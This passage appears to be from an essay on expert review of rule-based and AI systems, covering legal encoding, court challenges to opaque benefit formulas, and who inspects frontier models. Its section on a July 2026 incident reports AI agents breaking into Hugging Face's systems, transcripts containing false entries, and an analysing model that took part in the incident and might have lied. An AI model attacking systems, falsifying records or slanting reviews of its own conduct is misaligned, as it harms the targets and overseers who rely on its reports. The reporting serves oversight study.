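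It also proposes having several people inspect the same spreadsheet independently, which lets researchers estimate how many errors everyone missed. Suppose one inspector finds 12 errors, another finds 10, and six errors are on both lists. The second inspector found half of the first one's errors. If she also found half of all the errors, there are about 20 in total. The two found 16 between them, so about four remain. This method doesn't require planting errors, but it underestimates the total if both inspectors notice the same easy ones.

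Trained people working carefully may therefore miss between a fifth and a half of the errors in rules that other people wrote. They may miss more in learned rules, which have no original text to check against. But a specialist reading ten rules in her own field might catch a larger share, because she has much less to check than someone inspecting a spreadsheet, which may contain thousands of cells.

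### What experts find in learned rules

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 seem to count how many errors specialists find in learned rules. More often, researchers ask specialists for an opinion. *Joint Optimization of Reasoning and Dual-Memory for Self-Learning Diagnostic Agent* (2026) describes a diagnostic program that writes new rules as it gains experience. The researchers asked a physician to score its reasoning and rules together, from 1 to 5, on qualities such as clinical correctness, usefulness and overall trust.

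Such scores can show whether a doctor would accept the rules, but not what share of the errors she caught, because nobody knows how many there were. A doctor might give full marks for correctness because the rules are right or because she missed what was wrong with them.

*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) describes research published in 2001 in which a program learned rules for diagnosing cancer and a radiologist also supplied rules. One learned rule, which linked the density and volume of calcium deposits to malignancy, was statistically significant, but the radiologist objected that it was risky without further evidence. The radiologist's version also required the deposits to have an irregular shape, which the data alone couldn't confirm.

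In 2012 the researchers drew the rules as a diagram and found a further problem. They expected the diagnoses to be monotone, meaning that a patient with worse signs should never receive a milder diagnosis. The learned rules, unlike the radiologist's, broke this requirement in one region of the diagram and would have classified some cancers as benign.

This is encouraging about experts, but it is a single case and doesn't show what the radiologist missed. It also suggests that experts and software could divide the work. The radiologist noticed a missing medical condition, which software couldn't have known about. The conflict between rules was easier to see in a diagram, and a program could check every pair of rules in a large set for similar conflicts. The expert would then have to decide only which signs count as worse.

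Researchers could measure how well specialists find mistakes by planting errors in rules from the specialists' own field. The results would depend heavily on the mix of errors. A cardiologist should easily spot a reversed medical relationship, like the one in the heart disease rules, but may not notice a threshold of 55 where the evidence supports 65. The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If an expert catches seven of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. If she catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 61% to 79%, but reading enough rules to contain 100 errors would take her many hours.

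## Whether experts agree on what complex rules say

Researchers can plant an error in a rule only if they know what the correct rule is, and specialists who read the same legal text sometimes disagree about that. Suppose a programmer turns a benefits statute into code, and benefits lawyers are evenly split between two readings of one clause. A reviewer will probably approve the program if it follows her own reading, so it has about an even chance of passing whichever reading it follows. Her approval is therefore mostly evidence of which reading she prefers. One specialist's approval is much better evidence that the program is correct if nearly all specialists would derive the same outcomes from the text.

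### Three coders and one copyright act

In *Encoding legislation* (2023), Witt, Huggins and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to turn parts of Australia's Copyright Act into logic. Each assistant first defined "atoms", statements that are either true or false, such as "the work is a computer program". They then combined these into if-then rules, which could express obligations, permissions, and exceptions that override a general rule.

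In the first week the coders worked alone, for up to 7.5 hours, on four exceptions that let people use copyrighted works for purposes such as research, criticism and news reporting. In the second week they worked on different provisions, which cover the rights copyright gives and what infringes them. They spent two hours agreeing on the main atoms, then wrote their rules separately.

For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of items the two had in common by the average number they had written. Two coders who wrote 60 rules each and shared 12 would score 20%. The researchers made the comparison twice, before and after a manual clean-up that mainly removed differences in naming, tense and layout.

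| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1, working alone | Week 2, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4% | 58% |
| Atoms, after clean-up | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after clean-up | 17% (pairs from 11% to 29%) | 39% (pairs from 27% to 53%) |

Other papers sometimes give different figures. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, put the second week's match between rules at 10% to 30% in full and 26% to 53% by meaning. In the original tables, the 10% to 30% range is from the first week, after the clean-up.

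The scores exaggerate the disagreement because they compare how the coders wrote the rules. "If A or B, then C" means the same as the two rules "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", but a coder who wrote the first would not match one who wrote the second. Some differences do affect outcomes. One provision gives copyright owners a rental right, except over computer programs. One coder wrote a single rule that required the work not to be a computer program, while another wrote a general rule and a separate exception for programs. The two versions agree whenever the file records whether the work is a program. If it doesn't, the first version does not grant the right, because one of its conditions is not established, while the second does, because the exception is not established.

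The coders also differed on how finely to divide the text. For the exception covering "research or study", one coder used a single atom and another used eight. An Australian court has considered research and study separately, so the single atom may lose a distinction that matters in some cases.

This was a small experiment, and its three coders had already worked together on a larger project. Because the provisions changed between weeks, the meeting may not account for all of the improvement. Witt and colleagues also don't report how often the three versions would decide the same case differently, which is what a reviewer most needs to know.

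### Tax preparers who should have agreed

Outcomes can be compared for tax returns because each return ends in a single number. In early 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, sent investigators posing as taxpayers to 19 randomly chosen offices of tax-preparation chains. According to GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014), the invented taxpayer in ten visits was a waitress with cash tips and two children, only one of whom lived with her. The other nine visits involved a mechanic and his wife, who both earned money on the side.

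| Refund compared with the correct amount | Preparers | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, ignoring a $1 rounding difference | 2 | |
| Between $52 too little and $45 too much | 4 | Various small errors |
| $100 too much | 2 | Various small errors |
| $654 too much | 4 | Left out the waitress's cash tips |
| $2,677 to $3,281 too much | 4 | Left out the couple's side income |
| $3,718 too much | 3 | Left out the tips and claimed a credit for the child who lived elsewhere |

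Unclear law does not explain these errors. GAO prepared the correct returns with tax experts, consulted Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation about them, and coached its investigators to leave preparers little room to legitimately reach a different figure.

Some preparers didn't know the rules. One told the waitress that she didn't have to report tips missing from her employer's wage form. Another, after checking with the office manager, said she could claim the credit for the child who stayed with her only at weekends, as long as nobody else claimed it. Others seem to have known the rules. Two showed the mechanic his refund with and without the side income, then left the income out. Of the 19 preparers, 12 failed to report income of this kind, and GAO's figures don't show how many did so knowingly.

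Preparers could agree and still be wrong. Three gave the waitress exactly the same wrong refund, so a second opinion could have confirmed the error. Preparers could also be right for the wrong reason. None of the 19 claimed the child-care credit, and neither family qualified for it. But several preparers told the clients that they couldn't claim it because they lacked the carer's Social Security number. A taxpayer who asks for the number and fails to get it can still claim the credit, so the same misreading could cost an eligible client money.

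GAO's sample is too small to represent the tax preparation industry. GAO visited only chains with at least ten offices, in one metropolitan area of a state that doesn't regulate preparers. It left out law firms and certified accountants, so it tested few, if any, of the people whom defenders of professional review have in mind. Audits of returns from 2006 to 2009, which cover far more taxpayers, suggest that 60% of professionally prepared returns contained errors, compared with 50% of self-prepared returns. But preparers get the more complicated returns, and some of the errors come from wrong information that clients give them.

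GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (February 2026) shows that little has changed, though it reports no new undercover visits. About 575,000 of the roughly 870,000 registered preparers have no professional credentials, and they generally face no tests or education requirements. The Internal Revenue Service tried to impose such requirements in 2011, but an appeals court ruled in 2014 that it lacked the authority, and Congress has not granted it since.

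Training may help. An analysis of audits for 2009 to 2011 found that preparers without credentials made more errors on certain tax credits than either other preparers or taxpayers who did their own returns. GAO also found earlier that returns from preparers in Oregon, which requires training and a test, had 72% higher odds of being accurate than comparable returns elsewhere. California has less stringent requirements, and its returns were less likely to be accurate than those in the rest of the country.

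### Turning the law into software

A programmer can't leave a clause vague if a program has to calculate with it. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko (2021) present Catala, a programming language they designed with lawyers for translating statutes into code. Each paragraph of the law gets its own piece of code, and an exception can override a general rule that comes earlier in the text.

The main example is a section of the US tax code on profits from selling a home. An owner who has lived in the home for at least two of the last five years pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for some married couples, and another withdraws the exemption from anyone who used it for a different sale in the last two years.

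A couple who make $600,000 on a house they have owned and shared for ten years pay tax on $100,000. If the husband had used the exemption on a flat 18 months earlier, the couple's limit would be the sum of what each could claim alone, nothing for him and $250,000 for his spouse, and they would pay tax on $350,000. Any careful lawyer who reads the whole section should reach both answers. But the Catala code also needs details that the section doesn't spell out. Catala counts time in days, so somebody has to specify how many days make "two years". That number could matter to an owner who lived in the house for separate periods totaling 730 days.

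Merigoux and colleagues report that they found a bug in the official program for French family benefits while translating the rules. Bae (2026) instead writes, in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, that the Catala version matched the official simulator and exposed a rule missing from OpenFisca, another program that calculates benefits. In both accounts, a fresh translation of the law revealed a mistake in existing code.

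Encoding a rule can also reveal a gap that careful reading misses. One provision of Italian election law distributes each party's proportional seats among 27 constituencies. Officials first give each party as many whole seats as its votes earn, then give the leftover seats to the parties with the largest remainders, skipping any party that has already reached its national total. The provision doesn't specify how this check fits into the allocation across the 27 constituencies.

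An invented example shows why that matters. Two parties, the Reds and the Blues, are each due one more seat, and the North and the South each have one seat left over. The Reds have the largest remainder in both places. If an official starts with the North, the Reds win that seat and reach their total, so the southern seat goes to the Blues. If she starts with the South, the Reds win there and the Blues win in the North. Each party gets one seat either way, but different candidates enter parliament.

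Coppola (2026), in *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, applied three readings of this provision to the votes from the 2022 election. Under the reading officials use, the order of the constituencies doesn't affect the result, barring ties. The second reading takes the constituencies one at a time. In the order listed on the official worksheets, it replaces four deputies with four others. Reversing that order changes six deputies, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. The third leaves two seats that the text gives no way to fill.

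Under the officials' reading, Coppola's program reproduced 389 of the 391 seats it modelled. The other two were among four that a parliamentary committee was already investigating. He claims only that the three readings are possible as algorithms, so a court might reject one or two of them. But each clause of the provision is clear on its own, so a reviewer who checked it clause by clause could approve it without noticing the gap. Coppola also cites an electronic vote count in New South Wales in which the law was ambiguous and certified software applied a defective reading, which changed the result of a council election.

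### Checking a reading against what people did

If experts disagree about a text, a reviewer could look at how people have applied it. Bae did this for a Korean rule on which companies count as small or medium-sized, a status that brings tax and other benefits. The rule draws on at least five provisions in a statute, a decree and their attachments. Listed companies state their status in every annual report, so Bae could compare his coded version of the rule with 10,901 yearly disclosures.

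His version agreed with 83% to 86% of the disclosures before he added a transitional provision, and with 89% to 90% afterwards. When the government changed the size limits in 2015, this provision let companies that qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. It is in an attachment to the 2014 amendment, so a lawyer who read only the main text would have misclassified some companies for three years.

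Lawyers could also dispute whether, after March 2018, a company that was still too large lost its status immediately or got a further three years. The two readings gave different results for 189 company-years in the data, and the disclosures fitted Bae's reading, the stricter one, in 130 of them (69%), which suggests that companies were divided. The disclosures show only what companies did, so if most of them made the same mistake, it would count as the correct reading.

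Programmers usually test such code less independently, against answers from someone who has read the same law. Bae warns that a program can then score well just by matching the grader's interpretation. He had four language models write versions of the Korean rule. In exploratory analyses, supplying the right provisions helped the models less when he graded them against the disclosures than against his own version, though he says this is partly due to how he set up the comparison.

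Even a reference version written by experts may not settle which rules are correct. Horner and colleagues compared rules from language models with an expert translation of an Australian telecommunications code. An earlier team had counted 65 terms and 36 rules in the relevant part of that translation, while Horner and colleagues counted 69 and 52. Their scoring also penalised models for adding rules that the law arguably supported but the experts had left out.

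An agency could have two experts separately translate a statute into code, then compare the results. Bae cites work in which software searched for cases that different coded versions of EU law decide differently. With such software, the experts would have to discuss only those cases. But comparing versions won't reveal a misreading that both experts share, and translation is slow. Horner and colleagues report, on anecdotal evidence, that an experienced coder can translate four or five pages a day. At that speed, one person would need at least about three years to translate the French tax code, and a second translation would take as long again.

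### Disagreement as a protection

Some legal scholars would object to trying to make everybody read a rule the same way. Coppola cites one of them, Laurence Diver, for the point that code runs the same way every time and lacks the room for interpretation that a legal text offers. McBride and Diver examine how code-driven legal technologies affect the law in *Research Study on Computational Law*.

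One defence of open wording is that legislators can't foresee every case. Australia's Copyright Act refers to "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work and to devices "ordinarily used to store computer programs". Drafters may choose such terms so that courts can apply them to technology that doesn't exist yet. A person who loses under one reading can argue for another in court or on appeal. Any coded version of a law is provisional because, as Horner and colleagues note, only courts can give an authentic interpretation, and only of provisions that somebody has disputed.

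A single reading can also do great harm if it is wrong. Australia's "robodebt" system automatically matched data to find people the government had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. The system contained legal errors, and the government raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts before settling a class action for more than A$1.8 billion. Officials working separately would have made mistakes too, but probably not all the same one, and their conflicting decisions might have alerted somebody to the problem.

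But two people with identical facts can get different results depending on who handles their case. The German rules on minimum numbers of hospital procedures show both sides of this. Whether a hospital below the minimum may still qualify depends partly on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about it. Over four years of decisions that Bae examined, the share of hospitals below the minimum that qualified rose from 34% to 64%. Insurers may have learned to judge these cases better, or hospitals with similar records may have received different answers in different years. A program with one fixed answer would have hidden the uncertainty about how to judge these cases.

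The defence works best for words that legislators left open on purpose. The Italian provision's silence about how to process the constituencies protects nobody, and no voter could plan around it. Merigoux and colleagues limit their language to areas such as tax and family benefits, where the law mostly describes a calculation, and they treat ambiguity there as a defect. The Australian coders used both approaches in one statute, writing ordinary rules where they could and marking vague terms with an asterisk to show that a person had to interpret them. An agency that did the same could automate the arithmetic and leave the open questions to officials.

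### What changes with a learned model

Experts don't need to interpret a conventional learned model to find out what it decides. If two of them enter the same loan application into the same neural network, they get the same score. They can still disagree about whether the score is right. If the lender grants the loan, they can eventually see whether the borrower repays. But whether someone is entitled to a benefit is a question of law, so no later event shows whether the model was right. To judge its answer, experts have to go back to the statute, where they may disagree again.

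Training can also hide such a disagreement. Suppose an agency trained a model on the Korean disclosures. In the 189 contested cases, 130 labels would fit one reading and 59 would fit the other. The model might adopt the majority's reading everywhere, or learn to separate the two groups of companies by some irrelevant difference. A reviewer could not tell from the model's output or weights that lawyers dispute the provision. A programmer who writes the rule by hand has to choose a reading and can note the choice beside the code.

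Language models don't always give the same output either. Horner and colleagues set their models to be as consistent as possible and still got different rules from the same legal text on different runs. A reviewer who approves one answer from such a system can't assume that the next applicant with the same facts will get the same one.

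## Who can inspect deployed AI systems, and what inspection has achieved

Even a highly skilled expert can't review a set of rules if its owner won't show it to her. In Houston, an expert working for a group of teachers could not reproduce their ratings because a software company kept its method secret. In Idaho, the state at first refused to release the formula that set disabled people's benefits, though it was a series of additions and subtractions that a bookkeeper could follow. Both disputes went to court, as did one over home care in Arkansas, and the judges' orders are some of the best evidence of what happens when outsiders try to inspect these systems.

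### Three formulas in court

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of help with dressing, bathing and other daily tasks disabled people on one Medicaid programme would get, which nurses had previously assessed. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Recipients sued in January 2017, claiming that the algorithm had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*.

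According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018), the judge barred the department from using the algorithm in May 2018 because the department had not given the public adequate notice before adopting it. He did not have to decide whether the algorithm gave people the right number of hours. Public notice lets nurses, disability lawyers and other specialists read a proposed rule and object to it, so the department had skipped the easiest chance for outside review.

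Within days of the order, the department had an emergency rule approved, and the judge ordered it to stop a second time, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge* (2018) reports. The programme served about 8,800 people. The state couldn't go back to relying on nurses' judgment because federal officials told it that they would not approve a method based on professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. The state's Supreme Court later overturned a finding that the department was in contempt of court.

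The Idaho case examined the formula itself in much more detail. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), an assessor visited each disabled person, filled in a six-page inventory of needs, and typed the answers into a program. For one woman in 2011, the program started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

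This is an additive formula, which Rudin would count as readable. But the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, written by the organisation that represented the plaintiffs, says that the state first called the reasons for its cuts trade secrets. A court order opened the formula to the public, and experts for both sides then examined the data behind it. The state had built the formula as follows:

1. It began with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010.
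2. It threw out about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong.
3. In about 640 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nobody in the state's systems.
4. Many others had missing or absurd entries, including a budget of $24 million.
5. It loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them.

So the formula was based on about a fifth of the original records. The court said 66% of the records went unused, apparently counting from the roughly 2,200 left after the second step. One region of the state was also substantially underrepresented.

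Reading the formula would not have revealed any of this, because $8,881.87 looks equally plausible whether it comes from good data or bad data. The experts needed records of how the state built the formula, the kind of records Selbst and Barocas recommend for rules that make no intuitive sense.

The state replied that 733 records were enough for statistical purposes and that the average participant spent less than the formula allowed. The judge answered that averages reveal little about the people at the bottom. The state's own staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or 360 to 540 of about 3,600 people, but the state had never checked how many people received too little. Staff had raised 62% of the individual budgets they reconsidered by hand, although people satisfied with their budgets presumably did not ask for a review. The state had since abolished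 these reviews.

A manager testified that the department had planned to test the formula regularly but had stopped on legal advice while the case continued. The lawsuit therefore delayed the correction of the faults it had exposed.

The experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, and the judge did not choose between them. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans for improving the formula and testing it regularly, defining the vague standard used to decide appeals, and finding a suitable representative for every participant who needed to appeal. He also ordered a plan to let people use their assessment booklets at hearings. The publisher had objected to copying the booklets, but a few points in one could change a budget by thousands of dollars. By then the plaintiffs' lawyers had earned about $400,000 in fees over four years, not counting their work on the motions he was deciding.

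Idaho later wanted to use a different assessment, but the publisher did not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. In 2023, another judge ruled that the state must either disclose the manual to people who appealed or find another vendor (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*).

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test scores had grown compared with the state average. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, almost nobody could check these ratings. SAS, a software company, calculated them and kept its code secret from the teachers and the district. The district did not audit the results, although it aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. The teachers' expert in the case saw far more of the code than any teacher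 could but still failed to reproduce the scores.

A teacher who found a mistake would have struggled to get it corrected. The district told teachers that changing one score meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change all the other scores.

Teachers couldn't check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, and the judge let their claim on that point go ahead. He thought the right remedy was to stop using secret scores for such decisions and let the company keep its secrets. He sided with the district on the separate question of whether the scores measured good teaching well enough to be lawful, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results.

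The case never reached a final judgment, and Education Week (2017) reported a settlement that October. The American Federation of Teachers, the teachers' national union, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on the scores, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Nobody showed that any teacher's score was wrong, since nobody outside SAS could recalculate the scores.

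These cases show that courts can stop the use of a system that outsiders cannot inspect, and can sometimes force it to be opened to inspection. But lawsuits are a poor substitute for routine review, because somebody must first lose enough to sue, then find a lawyer and wait for years. The plaintiffs in Idaho and Houston also relied on the constitutional duty of public bodies to decide fairly. A private bank does not have that duty, so the homeowner who was refused a loan has only her right to specific reasons.

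### Who can inspect the most capable models

Staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models have by far the best access to them. They can read the weights, the training records and the logs of what a model did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have teams working on safety controls, but none seems to publish how many people inspect its models.

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the largest public bodies that inspect AI systems. It has roughly 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Its budget is about £66 million a year, compared with about $10 million for its US counterpart, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more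 funding to guard against AI risks* reports. The government also set aside £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

The institute's small staff test how leading AI models behave, and they have found major safety gaps in every one they tested. One team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The staff pass their findings to the developers, who try to fix the problems. But Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that the institute can't approve or ban a model.

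| Who | How many | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own staff | No published count | Weights, training records and logs |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly 100 employees, not all of them testers | Models before release, under voluntary agreements |
| EU AI Office | No published count of staff who test models | What the law lets the European Commission demand |
| Outside team on the July 2026 incident | 3 | Records that OpenAI supplied |

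The table has too many gaps to add up a total, but I would guess that there are hundreds of outside inspectors, not thousands. Nearly all of them work on a few famous models. No comparable group inspects the formulas that state agencies use to allocate care.

Even the British institute's access is insecure, because it depends on other people's decisions and not just the institute's skills. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the US that could test Anthropic's Mythos model. By September it said that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the US access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review. In October the UK's AI minister said that the institute was testing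 the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list every model. He said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Six days to review a major incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and working conditions in unusual detail.

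They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices and ended up spending six, over three visits:

1. In late July they started with about 80 transcripts, each recording everything one agent had done and its reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more, and late on the last day it handed over 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used.
2. In early August they drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those to their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.
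3. In mid-August OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search that the reviewers could understand. This time they matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the set.

The sampling test was the most effective part of the review. It showed that the first selection had left out most of the evidence, and OpenAI responded by supplying a much fuller set. With one miss in 100, the reviewers could be about 95% confident that agents missing from their evidence had written fewer than 5% of the messages. But they estimated that they had covered only a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board, because parts of many transcripts were missing.

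Together the reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long, which was too much for anyone to read in full. Even at one million tokens each, they would take one person more than 30 years to read full-time at 250 words a minute. The reviewers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The agents searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the agents' processing limit tenfold, to 400 million tokens a minute.

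The AI analysts made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to catch. One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they were reading, and so tended to describe malicious acts too kindly. The reviewers had no time to read much of the analysis from several searches.

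More awkwardly, GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have.

Despite all this, the reviewers established which models were involved and that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They could not settle several other questions:

- They did not learn why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.
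- More than 7% of the transcripts contained some false entries. The reviewers found only small, obvious cases but couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.
- They could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and had also barred its own researchers from using it.
- They could not check many of the episodes that the AI analysts had summarised, because the transcripts were too long and hard to interpret.

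The agreed scope excluded three important questions: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report, and it limited that report to 30 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had more than 100. The reviewers state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. I find this credible because they list so many weaknesses in their own work, but readers outside OpenAI can't check it.

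### What the law requires, and when

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of human review. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include those that score people's credit or decide whether they qualify for public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people in charge can:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- interpret its output correctly
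- override or disregard that output
- stop the system

Those people must also know that humans tend to rely too much on automated results.

This duty concerns the person using a system, who may never see its rules. A benefits officer could meet every requirement and still miss a faulty rule, as people did in the apartment-price experiments when they could see the whole formula. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

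The Act gives inspectors more power over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from their developers, ask for access to the models and their source code, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and impose fines. A developer in the EU can't decline to be inspected, whereas in Britain it can. The Commission still needs enough skilled people to use that access.

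American states have turned to auditors. Illinois will require audits from 2028, so there are no results to judge yet. California's measure is a registry of AI auditors, which can help an agency find someone to hire but doesn't by itself let anyone inspect a system.

At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

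Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed the idea in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed Anthropic to it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators already inside a company would not have to wait for an invitation after an incident, and they would know how the company keeps its records, which the July reviewers had to learn in a few days. But the companies can interpret or withdraw these promises, and how useful the promises are will depend on whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish what they find.

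### Inspectors who depend on the companies they inspect

Critics worry that a small expert class will become too close to the companies it inspects. The July reviewers took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted its computing credits and worked from records that it collected. They also write that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. Reviewers who expect to need access again have a reason to soften their reports, even if no one threatens them.

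The small size of the group makes this worse. An accountant who loses one client can find others, but an evaluator of the most capable models has only a few companies to work with. Many people with the right skills have worked for these companies or could earn more by joining them.

Defenders reply that finance and aviation have had similar conflicts of interest for decades. Companies pay the firms that audit their accounts, and the US Federal Aviation Administration lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do some of the certification work on new planes. Outsiders often lack the detailed knowledge for this work, so requiring complete independence might make inspection less competent. Most company accounts are still reliable enough for investors to use, and flying is very safe.

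This is a good reply to the claim that paid or embedded inspectors are useless, but both industries also show how the arrangement fails. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned large consulting fees from the company and approved its misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress then created a board to inspect auditors and barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The aviation regulator had left Boeing to do much of the review of its own 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people.

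Inspectors in finance and aviation also have detailed standards, legal powers and independence that AI inspectors mostly lack. Auditors check accounts against written standards, and the law requires listed companies to give them access. After a plane crash, US investigators can demand records without the airline's consent, and they work for an agency that neither builds nor certifies aircraft. The July reviewers had none of these powers, though they could ask OpenAI for more data and describe what they didn't get.

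I think inspection suffers more when auditors depend on a company for access than when they depend on it for money. An auditor paid by the company can still find and report a fault if they have a legal right to see the records. Houston's teachers had an expert who was independent of SAS, but he could not do the job because nobody had given him everything he needed. Of the current measures, the Commission's powers come closest to fixing the access problem, and voluntary accords do the least.

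Stricter independence rules would also require more inspectors. A rule that barred people from reviewing a company within, say, three years of working for it would cause little difficulty in accounting, which has a very large workforce. In a field of a few hundred specialists, it could exclude many of the people who understand the company's system best. New specialists take time to train, as DEC found with the maintainers of XCON.
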